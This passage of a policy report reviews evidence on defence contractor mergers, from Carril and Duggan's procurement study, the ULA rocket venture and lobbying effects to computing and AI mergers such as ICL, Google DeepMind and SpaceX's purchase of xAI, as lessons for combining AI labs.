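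Carril and Duggan used records of 4.3 million contract awards and changes from 1985 to 2001. They divided the records into 97 markets, such as guided missiles, ships and construction, and calculated the index for each market in each year. Checking whether officials held fewer competitions in concentrated markets would not have shown the effect of mergers, because a market can become more concentrated and less competitive without one. For example, a company that finds a much better way of making something will win more contracts, and officials may stop asking for other bids because they already know who is best.

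To avoid this problem, they calculated how much each merger should have raised concentration, using only the merging firms' average market shares in the three years before it. The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta, for example, should have raised concentration substantially only in markets where both companies were already selling.

| Market | Lockheed's earlier share | Martin Marietta's earlier share | Predicted rise in the index | Actual rise the next year |
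|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.02% | 20.68% | About 1 point | About 60 points |
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | About 210 points | About 400 points |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | About 190 points | About 300 points |

Carril and Duggan then compared markets with large and small predicted rises, allowing for permanent differences between markets and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. They estimated that a merger of two firms with 10% of a market each would increase the share of spending that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. The share spent on cost-plus contracts would rise by about 5 points, from an average of 15%.

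Officials may have sensibly held fewer competitions because an auction achieves little with only one or two likely bidders, or they may have had no choice because only one company still made what they needed. The shift to cost-plus contracts could mean that the merged companies used greater bargaining power to pass risk to the government.

### The test with the blocked merger

These results would be misleading if companies tended to merge in markets where competition was about to decline anyway. To check, Carril and Duggan examined Lockheed Martin's failed purchase of Northrop Grumman as if it had taken effect in fiscal 1999. If the companies had been merging in anticipation of less competition, awards without competition should also have increased in the markets where this purchase would have raised concentration most. Carril and Duggan found no such increase, which supports their view that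 the completed mergers caused the change.

The blocked merger is an imperfect comparison because the government stopped it to protect competition. Carril and Duggan therefore also simulated random mergers between large contractors to see how often chance would produce results as strong as theirs. Chance matched the fall in competition about 4% of the time and the shift to cost-plus contracts almost 8% of the time, so the evidence for the shift is weaker.

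The size of the first effect is also uncertain. Carril and Duggan's estimate of the effect on competition falls by about two-fifths when they allow for trends each market was already following before 1994 (*Appendix for "The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement"*, 2020). The mergers probably made competition rarer, but perhaps by less than the example of 7 points suggests.

### Why costs did not clearly rise

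Less competition and more cost-plus contracts should make weapons more expensive, yet Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in costs. They looked at this in three ways:

- Total spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most, compared with the others. This is weak evidence about prices, because the Pentagon may have bought less.
- Officials made fewer changes to contracts in those markets after awarding them, and changes are often expensive. They probably cancelled slightly fewer contracts too.
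- Carril and Duggan compared 118 major weapons programmes run by companies that merged with 76 run by companies that did not. After a merger, total programme costs were 1% to 2% higher than they would otherwise have been, and costs grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The third comparison is the most direct, but its margin of error on total costs is wide enough to include an increase of about 10%, which would be a lot of money on a fighter. It also followed programmes already under way when their contractors merged. The Pentagon had chosen those contractors before the mergers reduced its options, so the comparison would miss any higher prices for later weapons. And if the mergers let all contractors charge more, comparing merged companies with the rest would hide the effect. Carril and Duggan acknowledge this last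 problem, but saw no large rise in costs in either group.

Hensel had also found that costs often fell. In her 2007 study, about 40% of the weapons systems had significantly lower cost estimates after their contractors merged, and 15% to 20% had higher ones. Estimates fell for about 60% of the aircraft, while those for missiles were as likely to rise as to fall. They fell for at least half of the systems at Boeing and Lockheed, but rose for 60% of those at Raytheon. A small average effect like Carril and Duggan's could therefore be the net result of savings at some companies and increases at others.

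Hensel published another study of the same question in 2010. Carril and Duggan used the same programme data but added programmes whose contractors had not merged. Hensel's study lacked that comparison, so a fall in costs after a merger may have had another cause, such as workers becoming faster at building an aircraft. Hensel's results show how much the outcomes differed, but they are weaker evidence that the mergers caused them.

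Carril and Duggan think monopsony best explains why costs did not rise. The government is the largest or only buyer of many weapons, and it accounted for about 70% of Lockheed Martin's sales. A contractor that raises its price on one programme may lose the next one, and Congress and the public watch the largest programmes closely. Customers would not have this protection in a market without a dominant buyer, and AI may be such a market.

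The monopsony explanation is plausible, but Carril and Duggan did not test it directly. Mergers may also have made the companies more efficient, and some of the savings could have offset higher profit margins. A buyer can threaten to go elsewhere only if another company can make what it needs, and the government did not rely on its buying power in 1998, when it told a court that Lockheed's purchase would raise prices and reduce innovation.

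Perry was later disappointed by the mergers. He had wanted contractors to cut their overheads, but he said they kept charging high overhead rates and competition became less effective. He thought the Pentagon would have been "better off with more, smaller firms than with a few large ones". He was well placed to judge, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement, and it conflicts with GAO's finding that the companies did cut their costs.

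None of these studies could measure quality. A company with fewer competitors might do less testing but charge the same, making the weapon worse value without raising its recorded price. Carril and Duggan also had no data on political capture, which they thought could become more likely as a few companies grew. Their records end in 2001, four years after Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas. A combat aircraft can take well over a decade to develop, so the first design to suffer from that merger might not have existed by then.

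## What the merged defence industry became, 2001 to 2026

The Pentagon encouraged its contractors to merge in 1993, but by February 2022 it was warning that the industry had become too concentrated. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors before the mergers and five afterwards: Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon.

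### Fewer owners for the same work

The starting figure depends on which firms count as prime contractors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* gives more than 75. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) traced the eight largest recent contractors and every defence company they had bought since 1976, and found that 225 companies had become six by 2019. The 225 received 33% of the Pentagon's contract spending in 1976, and the six received a similar share, 35%, in 2019.

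Counts for each type of weapon are more useful, because the Pentagon cannot buy a missile from a shipyard. The 2022 report gives these numbers of American suppliers:

| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Launch rockets | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
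| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

More than four-fifths of the total decline had happened by 1998. But the table wrongly names Boeing and Lockheed Martin as the two launch companies, although they had combined their rocket businesses in 2006 and SpaceX had been launching military satellites for several years. It also lists Hughes as a separate satellite maker, although Boeing bought that business in 2000.

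### Why the Pentagon changed its mind

In 1993 the Pentagon was paying for half-empty factories and wanted fewer of them. By 2022 it was more worried about shortages. It argued that a weapon with a single supplier is at risk if that supplier fails, and that companies with few rivals have less reason to innovate or perform well. It acknowledged that studies had found no strong link between consolidation and prices, and did not claim that mergers had made weapons more expensive.

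The Pentagon awarded about half of its contract money through competitions with at least two bidders, but for major weapons and equipment the share was only 15% to 40%. Mergers are not the only reason for this low share. A company that has won the contract for a fighter often owns the technical data that a rival would need to make spare parts or upgrades. The Pentagon can bargain for that data while several companies are still bidding, but it has much less leverage afterwards.

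Russia invaded Ukraine nine days after the report came out, and the United States began sending Ukraine large numbers of missiles. Raytheon could not quickly make more Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, because the Pentagon had not ordered any for about 18 years and some of the parts were no longer available. This was mainly a failure to place orders, since a second Stinger maker would also have closed its production line unless somebody had paid to keep it open.

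The government was already blocking some mergers again. In February 2022 Lockheed Martin gave up its plan to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*. Aerojet was one of two large American makers of solid rocket motors for missiles, and Northrop Grumman had bought the other in 2018. The deal would have forced Lockheed's missile rivals to buy motors from Lockheed or Northrop. In 2023 another contractor, L3Harris, bought Aerojet without a lawsuit.

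### The merged contractors' patents

Howell and colleagues looked for evidence that the large contractors had become less innovative. They counted how often later patents cited those of the 225 original companies and their successors, excluding citations from within the group, and compared this with the average for patents of the same year and technology. In 1976 the contractors' patents received 17% more outside citations than average, and in 2019 they received 60% fewer.

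By 2019 the contractors also filed a much smaller share of their patents in fields new to them than firms with similar patenting histories did. They earned about $8 of profit for every dollar they spent on research, compared with $5.50 at other companies in the same industries. Their patent filings grew about as fast as everyone else's until the early 1990s, then fell behind.

The timing fits the mergers, but it also fits the end of the Cold War and the growth of consumer technology, which drew many of the best engineers elsewhere. Few of the small companies that won traditional Air Force research awards had taken part in the big mergers, yet their patents had also lost ground since the 1990s, in much the same way, so something besides merging must explain at least part of the decline. Patents also miss much of what defence companies invent, since some of it is secret.

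### Contests open to any idea

The main part of the study tests whether the Air Force gets more innovation when it lets companies choose what to propose. The Air Force has long made small research awards to small firms through conventional contests, in which it specifies what it wants, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open contests, in which a firm can propose anything the Air Force might need.

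Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring ones until the money ran out. Firms just above the cut-off were probably very similar to firms just below it, so later differences between them are good evidence of what the award did. This method is called a regression discontinuity. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won such an award before.

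| Outcome by January 2023 | Average for all applicants | Effect of a conventional award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the small-business programme | 16.6% | No gain | Up 11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | No gain | Up 12 points |
| Any patent | 11.2% | No gain | Up 8.9 points |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | No gain | Up 7 points |
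| More than one further small-business award | 3.1% | Up 9.3 points | No gain |

Conventional awards mainly helped firms win more awards of the same kind. Open awards did better, even though they were worth only about $50,000, a third as much as conventional ones. They attracted younger firms and more firms from places such as Silicon Valley, which could have explained the difference. But open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional contests, so the result does not depend only on new applicants.

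The exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Open awards did 20 points better than conventional ones at leading to later Pentagon contracts, but the margin of error runs from about 1 point to 39. The study compares two ways of buying from small companies, so it isn't direct evidence about mergers. It does suggest that a buyer who specifies everything in advance will miss ideas it has not thought of, which could happen in a single government project as easily as in a merged industry.

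Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, got its first government contract through an open contest in 2019. In 2024 the Air Force chose it and one other company to build drone aircraft, ahead of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. This shows that a newcomer could still enter part of the industry after the mergers. One success proves little about the programme, especially as Anduril had wealthy investors and might have got in without it.

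### One company for military launches

Rockets are a better test of what happens when the last two competitors merge. By the mid-2000s Boeing and Lockheed Martin were the only companies that could launch medium and heavy satellites for the US government, and their new rockets, the Delta IV and the Atlas V, were replacing older models. Both companies had expected many commercial customers, but few came. In 2003 the Air Force took seven launches away from Boeing because Boeing employees had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed's documents.

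In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed to combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Pentagon expected less competition and possibly higher prices, according to FlightGlobal's *DoD gives go-ahead to Boeing/Lockheed joint venture*, but it accepted the argument that one team operating two rockets would be more efficient and reliable. It wanted "assured access to space", meaning a second rocket would be ready if a fault grounded the first. Boeing might also have left the market if the businesses had stayed separate, because there were so few launches to share.

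The Federal Trade Commission let the merger go ahead in October 2006. The Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of The Boeing Company, Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2006) explains that it tried to prevent only those harms to competition that were not necessary for the security benefits the Pentagon expected. It imposed three conditions:

- ULA had to cooperate on equal terms with every maker of government satellites.
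- Boeing's and Lockheed's satellite businesses had to give other launch companies equal consideration and support.
- ULA had to protect confidential information that it received from its owners' rivals.

These conditions protected other satellite makers and possible newcomers, but they did not limit the price of a launch. IndustryWeek's *US Approves Boeing Lockheed Rocket Venture Despite Concerns* (2006) reports that the commission's competition office doubted the government would see much of the savings. SpaceX, which had not yet reached orbit, objected to the merger in its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006).

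ULA delivered the reliability it had promised, flying more than a hundred missions without losing a satellite. The companies had also predicted savings of $100 million to $150 million a year, but launches became more expensive. By 2012 the programme's estimated cost had risen so much that the Pentagon had to justify it to Congress under a law on cost overruns. The merger was only partly to blame, because the Pentagon was also buying fewer launches than planned and engine makers had lost the Space Shuttle's business. The cost of a single launch is hard to determine because the Air Force paid ULA roughly $1 billion a year to keep its staff and launch sites ready, on top of the price of each rocket.

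### How SpaceX got in

In late 2013 the Air Force ordered 36 rocket cores, the main boosters of the Atlas and Delta, from ULA without competition. SpaceX sued in April 2014, arguing that it should have been allowed to bid for some of the launches. Its Falcon 9 rocket was already flying, but the Air Force had not finished certifying it for military satellites. The two sides settled in January 2015, when the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition. The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 that May.

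In 2016 SpaceX won a contract to launch a navigation satellite for $82.7 million, about 40% less than the Air Force had estimated. ULA did not bid on that launch, but it cut jobs and costs to compete with SpaceX.

SpaceX did not have to depend on the Air Force while it waited, because it had a $1.6 billion NASA contract to carry cargo to the space station and commercial satellite companies were also buying launches. A newcomer to fighter aircraft has no such customers. The merger of Boeing's and Lockheed's rocket businesses therefore did less lasting harm than it might have in a market with only one buyer.

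Assured access was also weaker than it looked. The Atlas V used a Russian engine, which became a serious problem after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the Delta IV was too expensive to replace it on every mission. ULA decided to retire both and develop a single new rocket, the Vulcan. The Pentagon could get two independent suppliers again only because SpaceX had survived.

SpaceX then became dominant itself and has flown most American launches in recent years. In April 2025 the Space Force, which now buys military launches, gave SpaceX 28 of 54 planned missions, ULA 19 and Blue Origin seven. It divided the work partly to keep three companies in business. SpaceX also carries NASA's astronauts to the space station. During a quarrel with Donald Trump in June 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he would retire the spacecraft used for those flights, but he withdrew the threat within hours.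 SpaceX reached this position mostly by being cheaper and flying more often, but the government still depends on it, as it would if SpaceX had bought its rivals.

### Do companies lobby more after they merge?

Merged companies might also gain political power. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) gives a reason to expect this. If a new rule makes an industry's products more valuable, for example by keeping out imports, competing companies pass part of the gain on to customers through lower prices. A merged company can keep more of the gain, so it has more reason to lobby for such rules.

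In their simplest model, the price of a product is:

P = A + R − Q

A is the size of the market, R is the benefit from a favourable rule, and each unit costs 1 to make. Two competing firms together earn 2(A + R − 1)²/9, while a single merged firm earns (A + R − 1)²/4. If the rule raises A + R − 1 from 6 to 7, the two firms together gain about 2.9 and the merged firm gains 3.25. The merged firm therefore has about 12% more to gain from persuading officials to adopt the rule.

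To test the idea, Cowgill and colleagues studied companies in all industries that were registered with the US financial regulator from 1999 to 2017. They compared the merging firms' combined lobbying spending before and after each merger, so that adding two budgets together would not count as an increase. One method followed firms over time. The other used economy-wide merger waves, which affected some firms more than others for reasons that probably had little to do with lobbying.

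The average merger raised lobbying spending by $70,000 to $180,000 every six months, or about 15% to 35% of what the merging firms had been spending. The increase was larger when the companies were big or in the same industry. Mergers also made companies 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, when only 8% of firms lobbied. Campaign contributions rose by $4,000 to $10,000, but this result did not hold in every version of the analysis.

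Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that companies lobbied more before their mergers, as they might have done to win approval. Their study is the best available evidence that merging itself increases political activity. However, the result is an average for the whole economy and may not apply to defence, where the largest contractors were already lobbying heavily. The study also measures what companies spent, not whether they got what they wanted. It had not yet been peer reviewed.

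### Officials who join contractors

In 2019, according to GAO, 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials who had left the Pentagon since 2014. All but 102 had worked on buying weapons and services (*1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds*, 2021). The 1,718 were about 1.7% of the roughly 100,000 such officials who left in those years.

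In an earlier count, GAO found 2,435 former officials working at 52 contractors in 2006, most of them at seven companies. At least 422 could have been working on contracts related to their old agencies. The two counts cover different companies, so they cannot show whether more officials moved to contractors over time. To measure the effect of mergers, researchers would need to compare hiring by the same companies before and after they merged.

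These figures show only that contractors have an opportunity to influence officials, and contractors hire many former officials for their skills. Darleen Druyun's case is much stronger evidence of political capture. Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, negotiated with Boeing over a large deal for refuelling aircraft while discussing a job there. She later admitted favouring Boeing in several negotiations, and in 2004 a court sentenced her to nine months in prison. Officials could seek jobs from contractors before the mergers too, but there are now fewer large employers, so an official who offends one loses a larger share of the possible jobs.

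### The F-35 and jobs in nearly every state

Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter has suppliers in nearly every state, so most members of Congress have some reason to support it. In *Promising the Sky* (2014), William Hartung, a critic of military spending, disputed the company's claim at the time that the program supported 125,000 jobs in 46 states. He argued that the real number was probably less than half that and that most of the jobs were in Texas and California. Even a few jobs in a state may be enough for a company to ask its senators for help.

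Contractors were spreading work across many states long before the 1990s mergers. The B-1 bomber, for example, had suppliers in 48 states. The F-35's supplier map is therefore evidence of political influence, but not of an effect of merging.

Jobs can also lead Congress to protect competition. From 2006 the Pentagon tried to cancel a second F-35 engine, made by General Electric and Rolls-Royce, because it thought one engine was enough. Members of Congress from places that would build the second engine helped keep the programme going until 2011. Like the Space Launch System's supporters, they had a local interest, but they were defending an alternative to the main supplier.

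### Contractors and the government in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried to bring in new suppliers by awarding contracts faster. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in November 2025 that he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He had already told the Pentagon to prefer "other transactions", which are exempt from many of the usual rules on competition and accounting, when buying software. The number of these awards was growing before he took office, from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion.

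Faster contracts make it easier for small firms to enter, but they make favouritism harder to detect. Frank Kendall, who once ran Pentagon procurement, has supported some of these faster agreements but told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they carry a risk of corruption. A company that succeeds with a prototype can move to production without competing again, so an agreement meant to help newcomers can also lock in the first one chosen.

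The administration has also put more pressure on the established contractors. In January 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop poorly performing contractors from buying back their own shares. The same month, the Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's missile business, which includes the rocket motor business it got from Aerojet. The money should help increase production, but the investment creates the same conflict of interest as the Commerce Department's shares in chip companies, because the Pentagon also buys from L3Harris's rivals.

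New companies are seeking influence too. The Bulletin examined nine AI companies that work with the Pentagon or own large stakes in companies that do. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. They still spend far less than the five big contractors, but their spending grew without a merger among the nine. Several senior officials came from the technology industry or its investors, including Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, who used to work for Anduril. In the summer of 2026 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm funds defence companies, joined the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board.

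The Pentagon has less bargaining power over its AI suppliers than over the makers of missiles and fighters. Lauren Dailey, who used to buy technology for the Pentagon in Silicon Valley, said in 2021 that it was "not even an important minority buyer" there. In spring 2026 Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX were among the companies that agreed to provide AI for its classified networks, but most of them earn far more from other customers.

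## Mergers in computing and in AI itself, 1968 to 2026

A merged AI lab would have more in common with a computer company than with a bomb factory or an aircraft maker. A computer company's customers build their own work on its products, and its technology can go out of date in a few years.

### International Computers Limited

In the 1960s the American company IBM dominated the world computer market. Britain had two large makers of business computers, International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) and English Electric Computers. In March 1968 Tony Benn, the minister of technology, announced that they would merge to form International Computers Limited (ICL). Benn told Parliament that even after the merger, ICL would be one-twentieth the size of IBM, according to Hansard (1968), the official record of debates.

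Benn's reasons were much like those for Airbus. Unlike British firms, American makers could spread their research costs over an enormous home market, which included defence and space spending. Benn also worried about the cost of importing computers. The government promised £17 million: £13.5 million in research grants over four years and £3.5 million for 10.5% of the shares. It could appoint a director but said it would stay out of daily management. When an MP asked why the money could not come from the stock market, Benn replied that private investors would not supply research funds of this kind.

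The two companies had been talking for about three years, and the worst obstacle was that their computers were incompatible. ICT's 1900 series stored text in six-bit characters, while English Electric's System 4 used the eight-bit units of IBM's machines, so programs that customers had spent years writing for one would not run on the other. Benn explained in a later debate that the deadlock broke in 1967, when experts from both firms concluded that a new range could run work from both. He also insisted that ICL keep making and servicing the two old ranges in the meantime. The merger was meant partly to avoid duplicated research, but for several years ICL had to support two families of computers while it designed a third. The new board reportedly decided to drop the 1900 series and then changed its mind, and most of English Electric's directors resigned.

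The third family, the 2900 series, came out in October 1974 and could imitate both older designs. According to John Garrett, an opposition MP, ICL had spent about £500 million on it by 1981 (Hansard, 1981). A new range would have been expensive even without a merger, so only part of this sum was the cost of compatibility. But the original government grant clearly covered very little of it.

ICL did well for a while. Its yearly sales rose from £150 million in 1972 to £624 million in 1979. Two of the American firms that Benn had said it would surpass left the computer business, General Electric in 1970 and RCA in 1971. English Electric had licensed the System 4 design from RCA, so without the merger it would soon have lost its source of new models. This is probably the best argument that the merger kept a British industry going.

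The government sold its shares in 1979 at a profit of £24 million. Little more than a year later ICL was losing money, and in March 1981 Keith Joseph, an industry secretary who generally opposed state help for companies, offered to guarantee up to £200 million of its bank loans for two years. His reason, recorded in Hansard, was that some 20 government departments used ICL machines worth more than £300 million for work such as tax collection and defence, and any doubt about the service would have been very expensive for taxpayers. The British government was ICL's largest customer, but unlike the Pentagon it had little bargaining power, because it could not quickly move its programs to another maker's machines.

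Garrett blamed ICL's troubles on high interest rates, a strong pound and price cuts by IBM. Other MPs thought ICL was trying to compete across the whole market with a company 15 times its size. Both explanations are plausible, and the merger had made the second problem more likely by giving one firm the role of an entire national industry.

New managers cut thousands of jobs. The managing director, Robb Wilmot, also cancelled ICL's own work on advanced chips and arranged to use technology from Fujitsu, the Japanese computer maker, according to BCS, the British professional body for computing. STC, a British telecommunications firm, took over ICL in 1984. In July 1990 Fujitsu agreed to buy ICL for $1.2 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Fujitsu in $1.2-Billion Buyout of British Firm*, 1990), with STC keeping a fifth of the shares. By 1996 ICL was planning to stop making computers and rely on services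 (Bowen, *PCs go out with the post*, 1996).

The merger therefore gave Britain an independent computer maker for about 22 years. It never made ICL big enough to solve the problem Benn had described, but it would be unfair to say that it ruined the company, since most of ICL's European rivals did no better (Siemens took over Nixdorf, a German maker, in the same year).

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

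While ICL was turning to Fujitsu for chips, Fujitsu was part of a joint attempt to overtake the Americans in AI. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Eight electronics companies lent researchers to a new institute in Tokyo, and the government spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million. The project was a research consortium like SEMATECH, but its goal was much more ambitious.

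The project bet on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can conclude that Ann is Carla's grandmother. Real problems need far more steps, so the researchers planned to have hundreds of processors apply rules at the same time. They expected such machines to eventually understand speech, translate languages and give expert advice.

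By 1992 they had built working parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and a programming language called KL1. One of their theorem-proving programs soon settled some open questions in algebra. Ordinary logic programs try one possibility and go back to try another if it fails. That was hard to organise across many processors, so KL1 programs committed to one branch, and programmers had to write any search by hand. The machines were fast, but this compromise meant they did less of the reasoning automatically than originally planned.

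Industry had little reason to adopt them. American workstations with general-purpose chips ran software that companies already owned, and they improved so quickly that special hardware soon lost most of its advantage. The market for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, also collapsed in the late 1980s. The ministry eventually offered the project's software free to anyone.

If Japan had backed neural networks, the method behind today's AI, its Fifth Generation project would still have failed within ten years, because 1980s computers were too slow and data too scarce for neural networks to do what the project promised. The more avoidable mistake was tying an uncertain theory to hardware that had little other use. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which pursued several routes to a bomb, the Fifth Generation project pursued only variations on one idea.

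The damage was limited because the companies had kept their own laboratories and product lines. The main effect abroad was alarm, which led the United States and Britain to start large computing programmes. The United States spent about $1 billion on its programme over ten years.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is the best example of two leading AI research groups combining. Google founded Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. It ran them separately until 20 April 2023, when it combined them as Google DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) described this as an attempt to avoid falling behind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said one team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis told staff that another aim was safer and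 more responsible development.

The two groups had been duplicating expensive work. Brain had trained the large language models LaMDA and PaLM, while DeepMind had trained Gopher and Chinchilla, and each training run used chips the other group could have used. The merged group's first big project was Gemini, a single series of models that handle images and sound as well as text. The Next Web reported that Brain's co-founder Jeff Dean would lead this project, among others. Joining the code was much easier than at ICL because both groups already used Google's own AI chips and the same programming library, JAX. Even so, Google was still moving model-building teams into the new unit a year later.

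Some well-known researchers left around this time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned within two weeks of the announcement, but said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Llion Jones left that summer. He was one of the eight people who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other seven had left before the merger.

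Publication followed a similar pattern. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some generative AI papers for six months and had made others harder to get approved. But The Washington Post had already reported that Dean told his staff in February 2023, two months before the merger, that Google would publish research only after turning it into products. Outsiders learned less from Google's research after 2023, but fear of OpenAI seems to have been a bigger cause than the merger.

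In early 2023 Google was clearly behind. A promotional example for its first chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, was much more capable. The best version of the first Gemini roughly matched GPT-4 on Google's own tests, but it reached customers almost a year after GPT-4 did. When Gemini 3 appeared in November 2025, it led so many public comparisons that OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red", as Google's managers had done after ChatGPT came out. By September 2026 Google had lost that lead, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI were at the top of the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

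Google's models did improve from 2023 to 2025, and the merger probably helped by putting more chips behind one model. But its effect can't be separated from those of other changes. Google also greatly increased its spending on data centres and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's authors, who then helped lead Gemini. Competition from ChatGPT would have forced Google to change even without the merger, and Anthropic's models also improved enormously in these years without one. To credit the merger with more than some of the gain, we would need to know what Brain and DeepMind could have built with the same money had they stayed separate.

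The merger was also unusually easy because one company already owned both groups. It had no shareholders to persuade, customers to move or competing cloud contracts to reconcile. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have all three problems.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The closest thing to a government-backed merger of AI companies so far is between two smaller ones. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, agreed in April 2026 to take over Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a rival to OpenAI. They signed the final agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval, according to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*.

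The April plan valued the combined company at about $20 billion. CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* notes that Aleph Alpha's shareholders would reportedly get about 10% of it. That stake is worth around $2 billion, though Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts showed revenue of less than €1 million in 2023. Cohere was evidently paying for something other than current sales, and The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that a major attraction was Aleph Alpha's contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg. Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl and part of Aleph Alpha, is investing €500 million and will supply computing capacity.

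Both governments support the deal because they want "sovereign AI", meaning systems that customers can run under their own control without relying on American or Chinese suppliers. Germany plans to be an early major customer and to favour such systems in public purchasing, much as Britain favoured ICL. Such preference can help a young company survive, but it also makes sales a poor test of the product's quality. Canada may also add money, since ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) mentions a possible $3 billion from a government-backed consortium.

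Cohere should avoid most of ICL's trouble with incompatible products, because Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large language models in 2024 and turned to software that can use other companies' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, left before the merger. The deal therefore gives Cohere a way into Europe but adds little to its ability to train frontier models. Goldman (2026) points out in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* that Cohere had already struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is too early to judge the results of the merger.

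### xAI and SpaceX

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The deal valued the two together at $1.25 trillion, according to RB.RU's *Илон Маск ликвидировал xAI*. Musk said he combined them because AI will outgrow the electricity and cooling available on Earth and will need solar-powered data centres in space, according to Gamereactor's *Musk folds xAI into SpaceX in major tech merger*. Money may have been a more immediate reason, as xAI had lost $1.46 billion in one quarter of 2025, while SpaceX went on to raise $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July.

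No government arranged the merger, and it removed no competitor because SpaceX had no leading AI model. But NASA and the Pentagon already depended on SpaceX for launches, so one of their launch suppliers now also develops AI.

The clearest result of the merger between SpaceX and xAI has been money. Within about ten days of it, two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced that they were leaving, and by then half of the original twelve had gone. In March Musk said that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had to be rebuilt from the ground up, according to PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi* (2026). SpaceX has since trained a new model partly on data from Cursor, a coding tool it moved to acquire. It also brings in cash by leasing computing capacity to Anthropic, but this is hard to reconcile with the idea that putting chips and researchers under one owner lets a lab devote everything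 to its own models.

### Systems, staff and technical bets

The cost of a merger seems to depend heavily on whether someone is willing to retire one of the two systems. ICL kept both because its customers and the minister required it, and paid for a third system as well. Google could move quickly to one series of models because hardly any outside customers depended on the old ones. Even small differences can be expensive if nobody has the authority to remove them, as Airbus found with two versions of the same design program. Today's AI labs are somewhere between ICL and Google. Their customers can switch models far more easily than a tax office could switch mainframes, but many have built products around one lab's models and would want those products to keep working.

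Staff losses are harder to interpret. People left ICL, Google and xAI around the time of their mergers, but AI researchers often change jobs, and some of those who left had unrelated reasons. Staff who leave can start a competitor more easily now than in 1968. An ICL engineer who disagreed with the new range could not easily build a rival mainframe, but Aidan Gomez left Google Brain and co-founded Cohere, and Arthur Mensch left DeepMind in 2023 to co-found Mistral, now Europe's leading model maker.

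Choosing the right technical approach mattered more than size in Japan, and it also mattered at Google. Google researchers invented the transformer and had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT, but the company was slow to release it. OpenAI showed how many people wanted such a product, and Google then reorganised to catch up. If one organisation had controlled all Western work on language models in 2022 and shared Google's caution, no Western rival would have been there to reveal that demand.

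## Proposals to combine AI labs, 2020 to 2026

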